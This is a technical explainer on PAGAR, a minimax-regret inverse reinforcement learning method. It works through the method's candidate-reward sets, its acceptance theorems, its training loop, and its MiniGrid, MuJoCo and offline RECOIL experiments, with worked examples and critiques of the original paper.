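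Regrets are also easier to compare across levels than across rewards. All of PAIRED's levels share one reward function, so a regret of 0.5 means the same loss of reward in each. Candidate rewards must be normalised before their regrets can be compared.

The antagonist works in much the same way in both settings. A constant reward, under which all policies score the same, is like an unsolvable maze. The protagonist and antagonist tie, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. But they also tie when the antagonist has failed to learn the behavior that a useful reward favors, and the estimate is the same in both cases.

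## PAGAR: candidate rewards, regret objective and guarantees

PAIRED's adversary can use any level that its simulator can build. An adversary that picks rewards needs a tighter limit, because no policy can do well on a set that contains a reward and its negative. PAGAR uses demonstrations to set this limit, admitting every reward under which the demonstrator does well, even if another policy would do better. It then trains the protagonist to have low regret on all of these rewards. Zhou and Li prove that the protagonist succeeds at the task if the set contains a suitable reward and some policy does reasonably well on every member.

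### A task as a ranking of policies

A demonstrator's own reward can be a poor guide to the task. Suppose an expert driver always reaches her destination but takes the coast road for the view. Her favorite trip gets her there, but her reward might still rank an aimless drive along the coast above a direct trip inland. A learner trained on her exact reward could therefore fail to reach the destination if its training fell short of the optimum.

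Zhou and Li therefore define success without a reward function. In their definition, a task consists of a ranking of policies and a non-empty set of acceptable policies. The ranking may leave some pairs of policies uncompared, but it must place every acceptable policy at or above every unacceptable one. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which a reward function determines the ranking and only optimal policies are acceptable.

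Let L(r) be the lowest utility that any acceptable policy gets under a reward function r. If r is task-aligned, every unacceptable policy scores below L(r). A policy that scores at least L(r) under even one aligned reward is therefore acceptable. The learner doesn't know which candidates are aligned, so it tries to do well under all of them.

Zhou and Li's first theorem applies this idea by counting policies. Suppose there are 100 policies, of which 10 are acceptable. An aligned reward ranks those 10 above the other 90. If at least one candidate reward is aligned, a policy that ranks in the top nine under every candidate must be acceptable. The candidates are the rewards under which at most k policies, counting the expert's own, do at least as well as the expert. If k is 9 or less, the expert's policy ranks in the top nine under every candidate, so at least one policy meets this condition.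 But k must also be large enough for the candidates to include an aligned reward. If the expert never ranks higher than fourth under an aligned reward, k must be at least 4.

### Demonstrations as weak evidence

Counting breaks down when there are infinitely many policies, as there are with neural networks. Zhou and Li replace the count with the score that an IRL method gives each reward. The simplest is the max-margin score,

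J(r) = U_r(E) − max U_r(π),

where U_r(E) is the average utility of the demonstrations and the maximum is over all policies the learner can represent. If the expert's policy is one of these, −J(r) is the expert's regret, and J(r) is zero when the expert is optimal and negative otherwise. The candidate set is

R_{E,δ} = {r : J(r) ≥ δ}.

With δ = −2, for example, the set contains every reward under which the best policy beats the expert by at most 2. Setting δ to δ*, the highest score any reward can get, keeps only the rewards that are optimal under ordinary IRL, and lowering δ enlarges the set. In Zhou and Li's conference slides, δ is an upper limit on a loss instead of a lower limit on a score, so its sign is reversed.

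Ordinary IRL uses demonstrations to find the reward that fits best. PAGAR treats them as weak evidence, showing only that the expert does well under the right reward. Zhou and Li call the method semi-supervised because the demonstrations determine which rewards are in the candidate set, but no labels identify the right ones. The adversary chooses among these rewards by regret alone. In the 2023 version of the paper, the set was whatever optimal or intermediate solutions an IRL algorithm had produced, and the threshold δ was added later.

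There are reasons to distrust the reward function that best fits the demonstrations. Zhou and Li cite a bound by Luca Viano and colleagues for demonstrations from an environment whose dynamics differ from the learner's. The utilities of the expert and the trained policy, measured by the expert's reward, can differ by up to 2γ · max|r| / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference in transition probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a difference of 0.01 allows a gap of 198, when the largest possible gap is 200. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing in this case, though real gaps may be smaller. Zhou and Li derive a similar bound for small numbers of demonstrations.

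### The regret objective

PAGAR looks for the protagonist policy π_P that solves

min over π_P of max over r in R_{E,δ} of [max over π_A of U_r(π_A) − U_r(π_P)].

Here π_A is the antagonist. With the max-margin score, regret splits into two parts:

Regret(π, r) = [U_r(E) − U_r(π)] − J(r).

The bracket is the expert's lead over the protagonist, which the adversary maximises in the imitation games of Syed and Schapire and of GAIL. The other term, −J(r), is the best policy's lead over the expert. To keep its regret low, the protagonist therefore has to do better relative to the expert under rewards that leave more room to improve on the expert. The expert's policy has a regret of at most −δ under every candidate reward, so if the learner can represent that policy, the largest regret of the policy PAGAR chooses is also at most −δ.

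Zhou and Li's 2023 version illustrates the objective with a five-step task in which the agent has to get from one state to another. At each step it can wait or move, and once it has moved it stays in the new state. The expert waits for one step and then moves. The two candidate rewards, X and Y, both give 2 for waiting and 9 for moving, and Y also gives 1 for each later step in the new state. The learner can choose only between waiting at every step and moving immediately.

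| Behaviour | Utility under X | Utility under Y | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11 | 14 | – |
| Wait forever | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Move at once | 9 | 13 | 1 |

The expert beats the best available policy by 1 under both rewards, so IRL scores the two rewards equally. The scores are positive because the learner can't represent the expert's policy. A learner that happens to pick X will wait forever and fail. Minimax regret selects the policy that moves at once. The paper gives the larger regret as 2, but 13 − 10 is 3, and the choice is the same either way. Maximin would choose to wait and fail, because waiting guarantees 10 and moving guarantees only 9.

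### A task with two required states

The main example in the later versions shows what δ does. From the start state, action a1 leads to state s6 without passing through s2, and action a2 leads to s2. From s2, the agent moves to s6 with probability 1/5, stays with probability 1/5, and otherwise never reaches s6. The task is to visit each of s2 and s6 with probability at least 0.5 within five steps.

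Let p be the probability of choosing a2. The agent visits s2 with probability p, so p must be at least 1/2. After a2, it can reach s6 in time by three paths, with total probability

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 = 31/125.

Its overall chance of reaching s6 is (1 − p) + 31p/125, which is at least 1/2 only if p is at most 125/188 (about 0.665). The preprint's main text gives this limit as 125/178 (about 0.702), but at that value the chance is only 0.472. Zhou and Li's published derivation gives 125/188.

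The candidate rewards give ω for being in s2 and 1 − ω for being in s6, with ω between 0 and 1. Zhou and Li score them with maximum-entropy IRL, a method that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. Given their demonstrations, the best-fitting reward has ω = 1 and a score of about 2.8. It gives nothing for s6, so the policy trained on it always chooses a2, reaches s6 less than a quarter of the time, and fails. The policy trained with PAGAR does the same when δ is close to 2.8. As δ falls, it chooses a2 less often, and it succeeds for any δ below 1.1.

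A rough calculation shows why. Ignore discounting and the five-step limit, and count the reward for s6 once. Choosing a2 then yields 1.25 steps in s2 on average and a 0.25 chance of s6, while a1 yields s6 for certain. The utility of a2 minus that of a1 is

1.25ω − 0.75(1 − ω) = 2ω − 0.75.

If the set contains every ω from 0 to 1, the policy's regret is 1.25(1 − p) at ω = 1 and 0.75p at ω = 0. These are equal at p = 0.625, which is in the acceptable range. If the set runs from some smallest weight m up to 1, the solution is p = 0.625/(1 − m) for m up to 0.375 and p = 1 for larger m. PAGAR succeeds only if m is below about 0.06, so the set has to include rewards that depend almost entirely on s6, even though these fit the demonstrations much less well than the best reward.

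Every δ below 1.1 works in this example because the family contains no reward function worse than ω = 0. In a richer family, lowering δ far enough would admit reward functions that favor avoiding both states.

No reward in the example is task-aligned either. Utility is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 under a reward that favours one action, and no reward on states and actions can rank the middle of the range above both ends. PAGAR's acceptance theorems need an aligned reward, so they don't apply to this task. The policy succeeds because the compromise between the two extreme rewards happens to fall in the acceptable range. If the task had required s2 with probability 0.7 and s6 with probability 0.4, the acceptable range for p would have been 0.70 to 0.80. The full set, with its answer of 0.625, would then have failed, and success would have required m between about 0.11 and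 0.22.

### Weights that depend on the policy

Zhou and Li's Proposition 2 is the result that minimax regret is equivalent to maximising a blend of rewards whose weights depend on the policy. The weight on r*, the reward with the most regret (or, if several tie, the one among them with the highest utility), is

w(π) = Regret(π, r*) / (c − U_r*(π)).

The rest goes to a baseline distribution of rewards, which Zhou and Li choose separately for each policy so that the policy's average utility under it equals the same constant c.

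Such a constant exists for every policy worth considering. Following Dennis and colleagues, Zhou and Li exclude any policy whose highest utility over the set is no greater than another policy's lowest. For each remaining policy, the maximin value lies between its lowest and highest utility, so the policy's average utility under some mixture of rewards equals that value, which they use as c.

For the delivery robot, c is 14/3, the utility that its randomised maximin choice guarantees. The weights come out as follows.

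| Behaviour | r* | Largest regret | Weight on r* | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r2 | 5 | 1.07 | −0.33 |
| B | r1 | 4 | −1.20 | 0.67 |
| C | r1 | 8 | 12.00 | −3.33 |
| 2/7 A, 5/7 B | r1 (tied) | 2.86 | −0.64 | 1.81 |

Each weighted utility is 14/3 minus the policy's largest regret, so ranking policies by weighted utility gives the same order as minimax regret. The weight on r* is positive when U_r*(π) is below c. When U_r*(π) is above c, that weight is negative and the baseline gets more weight. At the maximin mixture, U_r*(π) equals c, so the formula divides by zero.

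Computing the weights in Proposition 2 requires knowing the regrets, so to find the policy, the algorithm still has to search for the reward with the most regret.

### Why the adversary needs a mixture

Regret is convex in the reward, which made Regan and Boutilier's search for the worst reward hard. Convexity also means that regret under a weighted average of two rewards is never more than the same weighted average of their separate regrets, so an adversary usually does better by switching between rewards than by averaging them.

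Suppose the robot's adversary picks r1 with probability 3/7 and r2 with probability 4/7. The expected regret is 20/7 for A, 20/7 for B and 24/7 for C, so no policy has expected regret below 20/7. If the adversary instead averages the rewards with the same weights, A and B are both optimal for the averaged reward and have zero regret. So an equilibrium of PAGAR's game generally requires a distribution over rewards. In the imitation game, the payoff is the expert's lead over the policy, which is linear in the reward, so a single averaged reward works as well as a distribution.

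Zhou and Li also prove that the largest regret is convex in the protagonist's policy. Gradual improvement therefore can't get stuck at a poor solution, as long as mixing two policies means choosing one at random at the start. The result doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network.

### The weak and strong acceptance theorems

The two main theorems also use the quantities M(r) and H(r). M(r) is the highest utility that any policy reaches under r. H(r) is the highest threshold on utility under r such that every policy at or above the threshold ranks at least as high in the task as every policy below it. For an aligned reward, L(r) ≤ H(r) ≤ M(r).

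The weak acceptance theorem guarantees an acceptable policy. For a general set of rewards, it has two conditions:

- The set contains at least one aligned reward, and the largest value of M(r) − H(r) among the aligned rewards is smaller than the smallest value of H(r) − L(r).
- Some policy scores at least H(r) under every aligned reward, and its regret on every misaligned reward is below the smallest value of H(r) − L(r).

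The condition on gaps requires every aligned reward to agree closely with the task near the top of its range, and to leave a wide band of acceptable policies below that. The condition on regret requires one policy to do well under every reward in the set, including the wrong ones. That policy's largest regret is then smaller than H(r) − L(r) for every aligned reward r. An unacceptable policy has more regret than that under an aligned reward, so it can't be the minimax-regret choice.

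For R_{E,δ}, Zhou and Li replace the second condition with one about the demonstrations. Let W be the smallest Wasserstein distance between the demonstrations and any policy's trajectories, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Let K_r bound how fast the total reward changes with the distance between trajectories. The policy closest to the demonstrations earns at most K_r · W less than the expert, and the best policy earns at most −δ more than the expert, so the closest policy's regret is at most K_r · W − δ. The theorem requires this bound to be at most M(r) − H(r) for each aligned reward, and below the smallest H(r) − L(r) for each misaligned one.

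The strong acceptance theorem promises a utility of at least H(r) under every aligned reward. It keeps the condition on gaps and requires K_r · W − δ to be no more than the smallest M(r) − H(r), for every reward in the set. (A general version in the published appendix has the largest M(r) − H(r) here, but the proof needs the smallest.)

The delivery robot example shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose the task ranks policies by their utility under r1, and a policy is acceptable if it scores at least 8. Then r1 is aligned, with L = 8 and H = M = 12, and r2 is misaligned, because it ranks the unacceptable C above B. The minimax-regret mixture scores 64/7 (about 9.14) under r1, so it is acceptable. But the theorem doesn't apply, because only A scores 12 under r1, and A's regret on r2 is 5, more than H − L = 4.

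A simpler condition covers this case. If the set contains an aligned reward r whose margin, M(r) − L(r), is at least the minimax regret of the set, the chosen policy scores at least L(r) under r, so it is acceptable. For the robot, the margin is 4 and the minimax regret is 20/7. Zhou and Li don't state this condition, but it follows directly from their definitions and holds whenever the conditions of their weak theorem do. If the task accepted only scores of 10 or more, the margin would be 2, and the same mixture would fail.

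The strong theorem gets harder to satisfy as the aligned rewards improve. If an aligned reward ranks policies exactly as the task does, H(r) equals M(r), and the theorem requires a single policy that is optimal under every candidate. Zhou and Li suggest that the condition on gaps is easier to meet in tasks that end in plain success or failure. That is right if all successful policies count as equally good, because H(r) again equals M(r). But the weak theorem's other requirement then becomes harder to meet, because one policy must be optimal under every aligned reward.

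Nobody can check these conditions in a real application, because L and H depend on the ranking that the designer lacks. Zhou and Li think it reasonable to assume that the expert has low regret across the set. With the max-margin score, the definition of the set ensures this, up to −δ. The assumption that the set contains an aligned reward is harder to justify. Demonstrations can't confirm it, and it was false in Zhou and Li's example with two required states.

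### The two-sided risk in choosing δ

If δ is too high, the set may contain only rewards that fit the demonstrations well but are wrong. If δ is too low, the set admits rewards under which the expert does badly, and the protagonist has to trade off performance under those rewards against performance under the others.

The simpler condition gives a range in which neither problem occurs. Suppose that the expert is acceptable, that the learner can represent the expert's policy, and that the demonstrations reveal its utilities exactly. PAGAR's largest regret is then at most −δ. For any aligned reward r that the learner can represent, the resulting policy is acceptable if

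−(M(r) − L(r)) ≤ δ ≤ J(r).

The upper limit ensures that the set includes r, and the lower limit keeps the regret within r's margin. A δ within both limits always exists because an acceptable expert scores at least L(r). Suppose that under r the best policy scores 10, the expert scores 9 and the worst acceptable policy scores 7. Then J(r) is −1, and any δ from −3 to −1 is safe. At δ = −0.5 the set excludes r. At δ = −5 the set includes r, but the guaranteed score under r is only 5, below the acceptable minimum of 7.

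The range here has a width of 2, which is the expert's lead over the worst acceptable policy. The room for error grows with the expert's lead and is zero if the expert only just meets the standard. Small samples of demonstrations narrow the range further, because they make the estimates of the expert's utility inexact.

Zhou and Li also show that if ordinary IRL reaches an equilibrium, in which one policy is optimal under all the best-scoring rewards, PAGAR with δ = δ* gives the same solution as IRL. If the best-fitting reward is also aligned, the guarantee still holds when δ is below δ* by up to M − H for that reward.

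The PAGAR paper recommends starting with a small set of candidate rewards and enlarging it according to how well the trained policy does. This is practical if someone can recognise success when they see it, such as a robot reaching a target, even though nobody has written a reward for each step. Where people can't judge the outcome, the designer has no way to tell when to stop enlarging the set. A value of δ that works with one IRL method is also little help in choosing a value for another, because their scores use different scales.

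### Why rewards need a fixed scale

The max-margin score has a weakness that Zhou and Li don't discuss. Multiplying a reward by a positive number c multiplies its score and every regret by c. If the learner can rescale rewards freely, PAGAR becomes a form of imitation.

When δ = 0, the set contains exactly the rewards for which the expert is optimal. The expert has no regret on any of them, so the protagonist must also be optimal under all of them. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the class of rewards includes one that gives 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other action. A policy is optimal under this reward only if it takes the expert's action in every state it reaches, so the protagonist has to copy the expert.

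One might expect a lower δ to loosen this requirement, but with free scaling it doesn't. Suppose J(r) is negative. The adversary can use r at any scale up to c = δ/J(r), where the expert's regret is exactly −δ. At that scale the protagonist's regret is

−δ · Regret(π, r) / Regret(E, r).

Every reward with a negative score enters the set in this way, however badly the expert does under it. PAGAR minimises the largest ratio of the protagonist's regret to the expert's, and δ only multiplies the result. The expert's ratio is 1, so the protagonist must do at least as well as the expert under every such reward. If the expert is optimal under a reward, the adversary can scale up that reward without limit, so the protagonist must be optimal under it too. If the class also contains the negative of every reward, the protagonist must match the expert under all of them, like GAIL's learner when its adversary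 is unrestricted.

The effect appears in the robot example even without negatives. Suppose the expert always chooses B, and δ = −4. B's regret is 4 under r1 and 2 under r2, so both rewards qualify. PAGAR picks the mixture of 2/7 A and 5/7 B, which lowers the largest regret from 4 to 20/7. If the adversary may double r2, B's regret on the doubled reward is 4, so that reward qualifies too. The mixture's regret on it is 40/7, or about 5.71. B is now the only policy whose regrets are all at most 4, so PAGAR goes back to copying the expert.

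An upper limit on the size of rewards stops the adversary from enlarging them, but scaling rewards down still causes problems. A reward under which the expert performs very poorly can still enter the candidate set if it is scaled down enough, because the expert's regret shrinks with it. Scaling down an aligned reward also shrinks its H − L towards zero, which breaks the weak theorem's condition on gaps.

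Fixing the scale solves both problems. One way is to require the returns of the best and worst policies to differ by 1 under every reward. Another is to make the feature weights non-negative with a sum of one, as in the example with two required states. With the best-to-worst gap set to 1, δ = −0.1 admits only rewards under which the expert falls short of the best policy by at most a tenth of the range. The expert's regrets under a reward and its negative then add up to 1, so the two can't both qualify unless δ is −0.5 or lower. Fixing the scale doesn't change the result for δ = 0, so the designer also has to set δ below zero to leave the protagonist free to depart from a deterministic expert.

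## PAGAR: training loop and experiments

PAGAR's objective requires finding the best policy for every candidate reward, and then the reward on which the protagonist falls furthest behind the best policy. Nobody can compute either exactly for neural networks, so Zhou and Li train a protagonist, an antagonist and a reward network in turn, and estimate several quantities in the objective. Some of these estimates change what the loop optimises, which affects how much we can learn about minimax regret from the experiments.

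### One round of the loop

The loop starts from the demonstrations, the threshold δ, a penalty weight λ and three untrained networks. Each round goes as follows.

1. Run both policies in the environment and store their trajectories separately.
2. Update the antagonist by ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward, using its own trajectories. The objective includes a bonus for randomness.
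3. Update the protagonist in the same way on its own trajectories, together with a second objective that uses the antagonist's.
4. Update the reward to increase the antagonist's estimated lead over the protagonist. A penalty, λ · (δ − J(r)), pushes the reward back towards the candidate set if its score J(r) is below δ.
5. Raise λ if the reward's score is still too low, and lower it otherwise.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the protagonist.

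An existing IRL method computes the score J(r) by comparing the demonstrations with the antagonist's trajectories. Without the protagonist and the regret term, the loop would be ordinary GAIL with the antagonist as the learner. Zhou and Li call the procedure a meta-algorithm because other IRL methods can replace GAIL. They also combine it with VAIL and with f-IRL, which learns an explicit reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

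Even without estimation error, the loop departs from the stated objective in two ways. First, the antagonist should be optimal for the current reward, but the reward changes every round, so the antagonist is always partly trained for an earlier one. Its lead over the protagonist therefore understates the protagonist's regret. Second, the loop holds only one reward at a time, while an equilibrium generally requires a distribution over rewards. The loop can cover the candidate set only by changing the reward from round to round, and, like GAIL, it returns only the latest policy instead of an average over rounds.

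The penalty in step 4 also pushes the adversary towards the best-fitting reward, although in theory regret alone determines the choice within the candidate set. Inside the set, δ − J(r) is negative, and the loss keeps falling as the fit improves. This effect lasts until λ has shrunk. The versions for GAIL and VAIL avoid it by setting the penalty to zero inside the set.

### Learning from the antagonist's trajectories

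The protagonist's second objective uses an importance ratio,

ξ(s, a) = π_P(a|s) / π_A(a|s),

the protagonist's probability of an action divided by the antagonist's. It also uses the antagonist's advantage A(s, a), which measures how much better action a is than the antagonist's average behaviour in state s. Multiplying by ξ corrects for the fact that the antagonist chose the actions. The average of ξ · A over the antagonist's samples estimates how good the protagonist's choices would be in the states that the antagonist visited.

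The objective is the average of

min(ξ · A, clip(ξ, 1 − σ, 1 + σ) · A),

where clip keeps the ratio between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, and σ is 0.2 in the experiments. Suppose the antagonist takes an action of advantage 2 half the time and the protagonist takes it 30% of the time. The ratio is 0.6 and the term is 1.2, so the protagonist gains by taking the action more often. The term stops growing at 2.4, when the protagonist takes the action 60% of the time. For an action with a negative advantage, the pressure to avoid it ends when the protagonist takes it 0.8 times as often as the antagonist.

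This formula comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO uses it to compare a policy with its own recent version, so the ratio starts at 1 and stays close to it. PAGAR compares two separately trained networks, so the ratio can start anywhere. The formula rests on a bound that John Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015, and the bound's error grows with the square of the largest disagreement between the two policies in any state. Zhou and Li also state the result as an upper limit on the protagonist's lead over the antagonist, but raising an upper limit does not guarantee that the lead rises. Schulman and colleagues used the corresponding lower limit to guarantee improvement.

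In practice, the second objective lets the protagonist learn from shared experience: it has two sets of trajectories per round, while a GAIL learner has one. The extra data could speed up learning regardless of what the adversary does, much as imitating the antagonist helped in one version of PAIRED.

### Estimating regret without subtracting returns

Updating the reward requires U_r(π_A) − U_r(π_P). Zhou and Li found that the obvious way to estimate this, scoring each policy's trajectories and subtracting, gave results that varied too much. If each estimate has a standard error of 5, the difference has a standard error of about 7, which would hide a regret of 2.

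They replace the subtraction with a comparison of the two policies' actions in the same states. Let Δ(s) be the average advantage of the protagonist's action in state s minus that of the antagonist's. If the antagonist is optimal for the current reward with its randomness bonus, then

|U_r(π_P) − U_r(π_A) − Σ γ^t E[Δ(s_t)]| ≤ 2αγε / (1 − γ)²,

where the states come from the protagonist's trajectories. Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. A second bound uses states from the antagonist's trajectories and is larger by a factor of 2α + 1.

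These bounds are very loose. With γ = 0.99 (the value used in the experiments), α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is 1,980. A tighter expression in the proof gives about 182. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 200 in utility, so even the tighter bound rules out almost nothing. The estimate may still be good in practice, but the theorem gives little assurance of that unless the policies nearly agree.

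Zhou and Li then substitute the reward itself for the antagonist's advantage, which gives two losses:

J_1 = E_A[Σ γ^t (ξ − 1) · r] + C_1 · max |r|

J_2 = E_P[Σ γ^t (1 − 1/ξ) · r] + C_2 · max |r|

J_1 averages over the antagonist's trajectories and J_2 over the protagonist's. The adversary minimises J_1 + J_2. Suppose that in some state the antagonist takes action a with probability 0.8 and action b with probability 0.2, while the protagonist takes them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Without the max terms, each loss contributes 0.4 · r(b) − 0.4 · r(a) for that state. The adversary reduces this contribution by raising the reward for a, the antagonist's more likely action, or by lowering the reward for b.

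The max terms stand in for the error in the bounds. According to the appendix, C_2 is positive and C_1 is negative, so one term discourages large rewards and the other encourages them. The signs differ because J_2 comes from an upper bound on U_r(π_P) − U_r(π_A) and J_1 from a lower bound. Lowering the upper bound guarantees more regret once the bound is low enough, while lowering the lower bound only makes more regret possible.

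### What the reward losses miss

Using the reward in place of the advantage matters most among these substitutions. Unlike an advantage, a reward need not include an action's later consequences. With the randomness bonus, the optimal policy's advantage is the original reward plus potential shaping, r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s), where v is that policy's value function. Shaping leaves every regret unchanged, but it changes J_1 and J_2.

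Suppose a two-step task gives no reward for the first move, left or right. On the second step, every action gives a reward of 1 if the agent went left and 0 if it went right. The antagonist nearly always goes left and the protagonist nearly always goes right, so the protagonist's regret is close to 1. But neither policy's choice of action affects the immediate reward in any state, so the main terms of both losses are zero and the adversary receives no signal of the regret. If the reward function instead gives the 1 as soon as the agent goes left, the losses reflect almost all of the regret, although this is the same task with shaping added, apart from discounting.

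The substitution is exact when exp(r(s, a)) adds up to 1 over the actions in every state, because v is then zero. The GAIL version reads its reward from the discriminator as

r(s, a) = log π_A(a|s) + log((1 − D) / D),

where D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner. If D is 1/2 everywhere, the reward is log π_A(a|s) and the condition holds. The approximation is therefore correct once the discriminator can no longer tell the antagonist from the expert, and has no such justification earlier in training, when the adversary has most of its work to do.

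The appendix describes two losses that are not in the main algorithm. They compare the protagonist with the optimal policy for the current reward, using exp(r) as that policy's action probabilities. This could in principle correct for a weak antagonist, but it relies on the same condition.

### How the experiments set δ and λ

For GAIL and VAIL, the measure of fit is the discriminator's loss. A low loss means a good fit, so δ becomes an upper limit on the loss. In MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, Zhou and Li set δ to 1.2 for GAIL and 0.8 for VAIL. They started λ at 1,000 and multiplied it by exp(loss − δ) after every round.

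If the loss is the sum of the discriminator's two cross-entropies, as the paper's formula suggests, guessing gives a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A loss of 1.2 means giving the right label a probability of about 55%, and a loss of 0.8 means about 67%. The candidate rewards then separate the expert from the antagonist somewhat better than guessing. This set changes as the antagonist learns, whereas the set in the theorems is fixed. If the antagonist becomes indistinguishable from the expert, no discriminator can achieve an average loss below 1.39, and the set is empty. With δ = 1.2, λ then grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, or about 100 in 25 rounds, and the regret term loses its influence.

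If the code averages the two cross-entropies instead, guessing gives 0.69, which satisfies both limits. λ would then shrink whenever the discriminator did no worse than guessing, and the adversary would be almost unconstrained. The pseudocode does not resolve this, because the GAIL version adds δ to the loss and the VAIL version subtracts it. Anyone repeating the experiments would have to work from the released code.

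For continuous control, Zhou and Li instead set δ to δ*, the best achievable fit, and fixed λ at 1,000 in every GAIL and VAIL run except VAIL on the HalfCheetah task, which used δ = 1.0. A constant δ has no effect on the gradient, so these runs minimised a fixed sum of the regret loss and 1,000 times the IRL loss. Because δ* admits only the best-fitting rewards, the runs barely test larger candidate sets. Zhou and Li also don't report how performance changes with δ in any of the experiments.

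### Few demonstrations in MiniGrid

In DoorKey-6x6, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a target. In SimpleCrossingS9N1, it has to get past a wall through a gap. The layout changes in every episode, and the agent observes only a small area in front of it. The environment's reward is zero unless the agent reaches the target. Zhou and Li withheld this reward from the learners and used it to score the trained policies. The demonstrations earned an average reward of 0.92 on DoorKey and 0.93 on SimpleCrossing.

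With ten demonstrations per task, Zhou and Li compared GAIL, VAIL, the PAGAR version of each, and IQ-Learn, which learns the long-term value of actions without an explicit reward. The PAGAR versions learned good policies in fewer steps than the baselines. With one demonstration, they compared only VAIL and PAGAR-VAIL, and PAGAR-VAIL again learned in significantly fewer steps. They report these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

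The one-demonstration test is relevant to ambiguity because a single trajectory shows only one layout, so a discriminator can tell the expert from the learner by details unrelated to the task, such as the door's position. But learning quickly does not by itself show that a method avoided a misaligned reward. If a baseline reliably reaches the target after more training, its reward was good enough for the task.

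If the inferred reward were misaligned, the baseline would instead score well on that reward but still fail to reach the target, however long it trained. Zhou and Li do not report the policies' scores on the inferred rewards, so a low curve could equally come from unstable training or poor exploration.

Zhou and Li also changed the discriminator's output layer to test whether PAGAR's advantage over GAIL depended on the class of rewards. A sigmoid layer scores each action separately, while a categorical layer makes the scores of all the actions in a state add up to one. MiniGrid has seven actions, so a categorical discriminator's outputs average 1/7 and can't all equal 1/2, as they would when GAIL succeeds. They compared the layers on DoorKey and on SimpleCrossingS9N2, which has two walls. On DoorKey, PAGAR-GAIL outperformed GAIL with either layer and needed fewer samples. This result makes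 it less likely that the advantage depends on one choice of discriminator, but it doesn't show where the advantage comes from, because PAGAR has a second policy and extra trajectories with both layers.

The two methods may also differ in their reward formula. PAGAR-GAIL uses the formula with log π_A given above. If the GAIL baseline kept its usual reward, −log D, then PAGAR-GAIL differed from it in both the reward formula and the added adversary. Chirra and colleagues found that the choice of formula alone can make a large difference.

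### Transfer to new layouts

The transfer experiments test PAGAR's claim most directly. Zhou and Li collected ten demonstrations in SimpleCrossingS9N1 and trained the learners in SimpleCrossingS9N2, SimpleCrossingS9N3 (which has three walls), and FourRooms (which has four rooms connected by gaps). They call the setting "zero-shot" because they used no demonstrations from these new environments. But the learners still trained there, so the experiments don't measure how well a finished policy performs in an unfamiliar layout.

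Demonstrations from an expert that has only crossed one wall contain no views of two walls. A discriminator can therefore recognise the learner in S9N2 from the extra wall alone, and the best-fitting reward may penalise seeing that wall. A reward for reaching the target might fit less well but would still be useful in S9N2. The candidate set is meant to include such rewards, and δ was loose enough in these runs that it might have included them.

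PAGAR outperformed GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn in the new environments. In stating this result, the paper cites only the curves for S9N2 and S9N3 and omits FourRooms, the environment least similar to the demonstrations. The omission is probably a slip, since the sentence seems meant to cover all three.

The results are consistent with PAGAR having avoided a misaligned reward, and a small gain in speed would explain them less well if the baselines' scores had levelled off. They do not rule out other causes, such as the protagonist's extra data helping it find the target in an environment where successes are rare. A more direct test would be to freeze the rewards that GAIL and PAGAR learned, train new policies on each for as long as needed, and check which policies reach the target. For PAGAR, this would require saving the rewards from many rounds, because the final reward is only the adversary's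 latest choice.

### Continuous control

Zhou and Li also tested PAGAR on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They compared it with f-IRL on Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. PAGAR reached the same performance in fewer iterations on all four tasks, with the largest reductions on Ant and Walker2d.

For the comparison with GAIL and VAIL, the demonstrations were as follows.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average return of demonstrations |
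|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 10 | 4,133 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 1,798 |
| Hopper | 100 | 3,586 |
| InvertedPendulum | 10 | 1,000 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 122 |

PAGAR eventually performed about as well as GAIL and VAIL but took fewer iterations, only half as many on HalfCheetah. IQ-Learn did badly on Walker2d but beat every other method by a large margin on one task, apparently HalfCheetah. IQ-Learn updates its policy at every time step, so it made 2,048 times as many updates as appear in the plots.

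The baselines reached the same final performance, so their rewards were evidently adequate and left little misalignment for PAGAR to correct. A wider choice of rewards is also unlikely to explain the faster learning, because δ was set to δ*. The second policy and its trajectories are more plausible causes.

Zhou and Li had expected the conditions of their theorems to hold more easily in tasks that end in success or failure. PAGAR's clearest gains were in MiniGrid, which fits this expectation. But the MiniGrid experiments also used a looser δ and a λ that adapted during training, so the results can't separate the effect of the task from that of these settings.

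### Counting the antagonist's steps

PAGAR runs two policies in the environment, while the baselines run one. In the MuJoCo experiments with GAIL and VAIL, each iteration included 2,048 steps of data collection. If each of PAGAR's policies collects that many, an iteration uses 4,096 steps, so on HalfCheetah PAGAR needs as many environment steps as the baselines even though it takes half as many iterations.

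The plots for MiniGrid and f-IRL have time steps on the horizontal axis instead of iterations, but Zhou and Li do not state whether these include the antagonist's steps. If only the protagonist's steps are counted, a fair comparison would require stretching PAGAR's curves to twice their length. A baseline with twice as much data per round would remove this uncertainty.

Computation also increases because each round updates two policies, although Zhou and Li point out that the two updates can run in parallel. The only computation the reward losses add is evaluating the reward along trajectories that the policies have already collected. The networks were small, and all experiments ran on a desktop with a four-core processor and an inexpensive graphics card. Zhou and Li do not give training times.

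### Offline tests with RECOIL

The only experiment with a table of results is offline, so the learner has only recorded data and cannot try actions itself. Zhou and Li combined PAGAR with RECOIL, which Harshit Sikchi and colleagues published in 2024. RECOIL learns from expert trajectories and a larger set of poor ones. Zhou and Li took these from the "expert" and "random" datasets of D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control data. The scores are averages over four seeds and appear to be on D4RL's usual scale, where 100 is about expert level.

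| Task | RECOIL | PAGAR-RECOIL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 | 4.29 |
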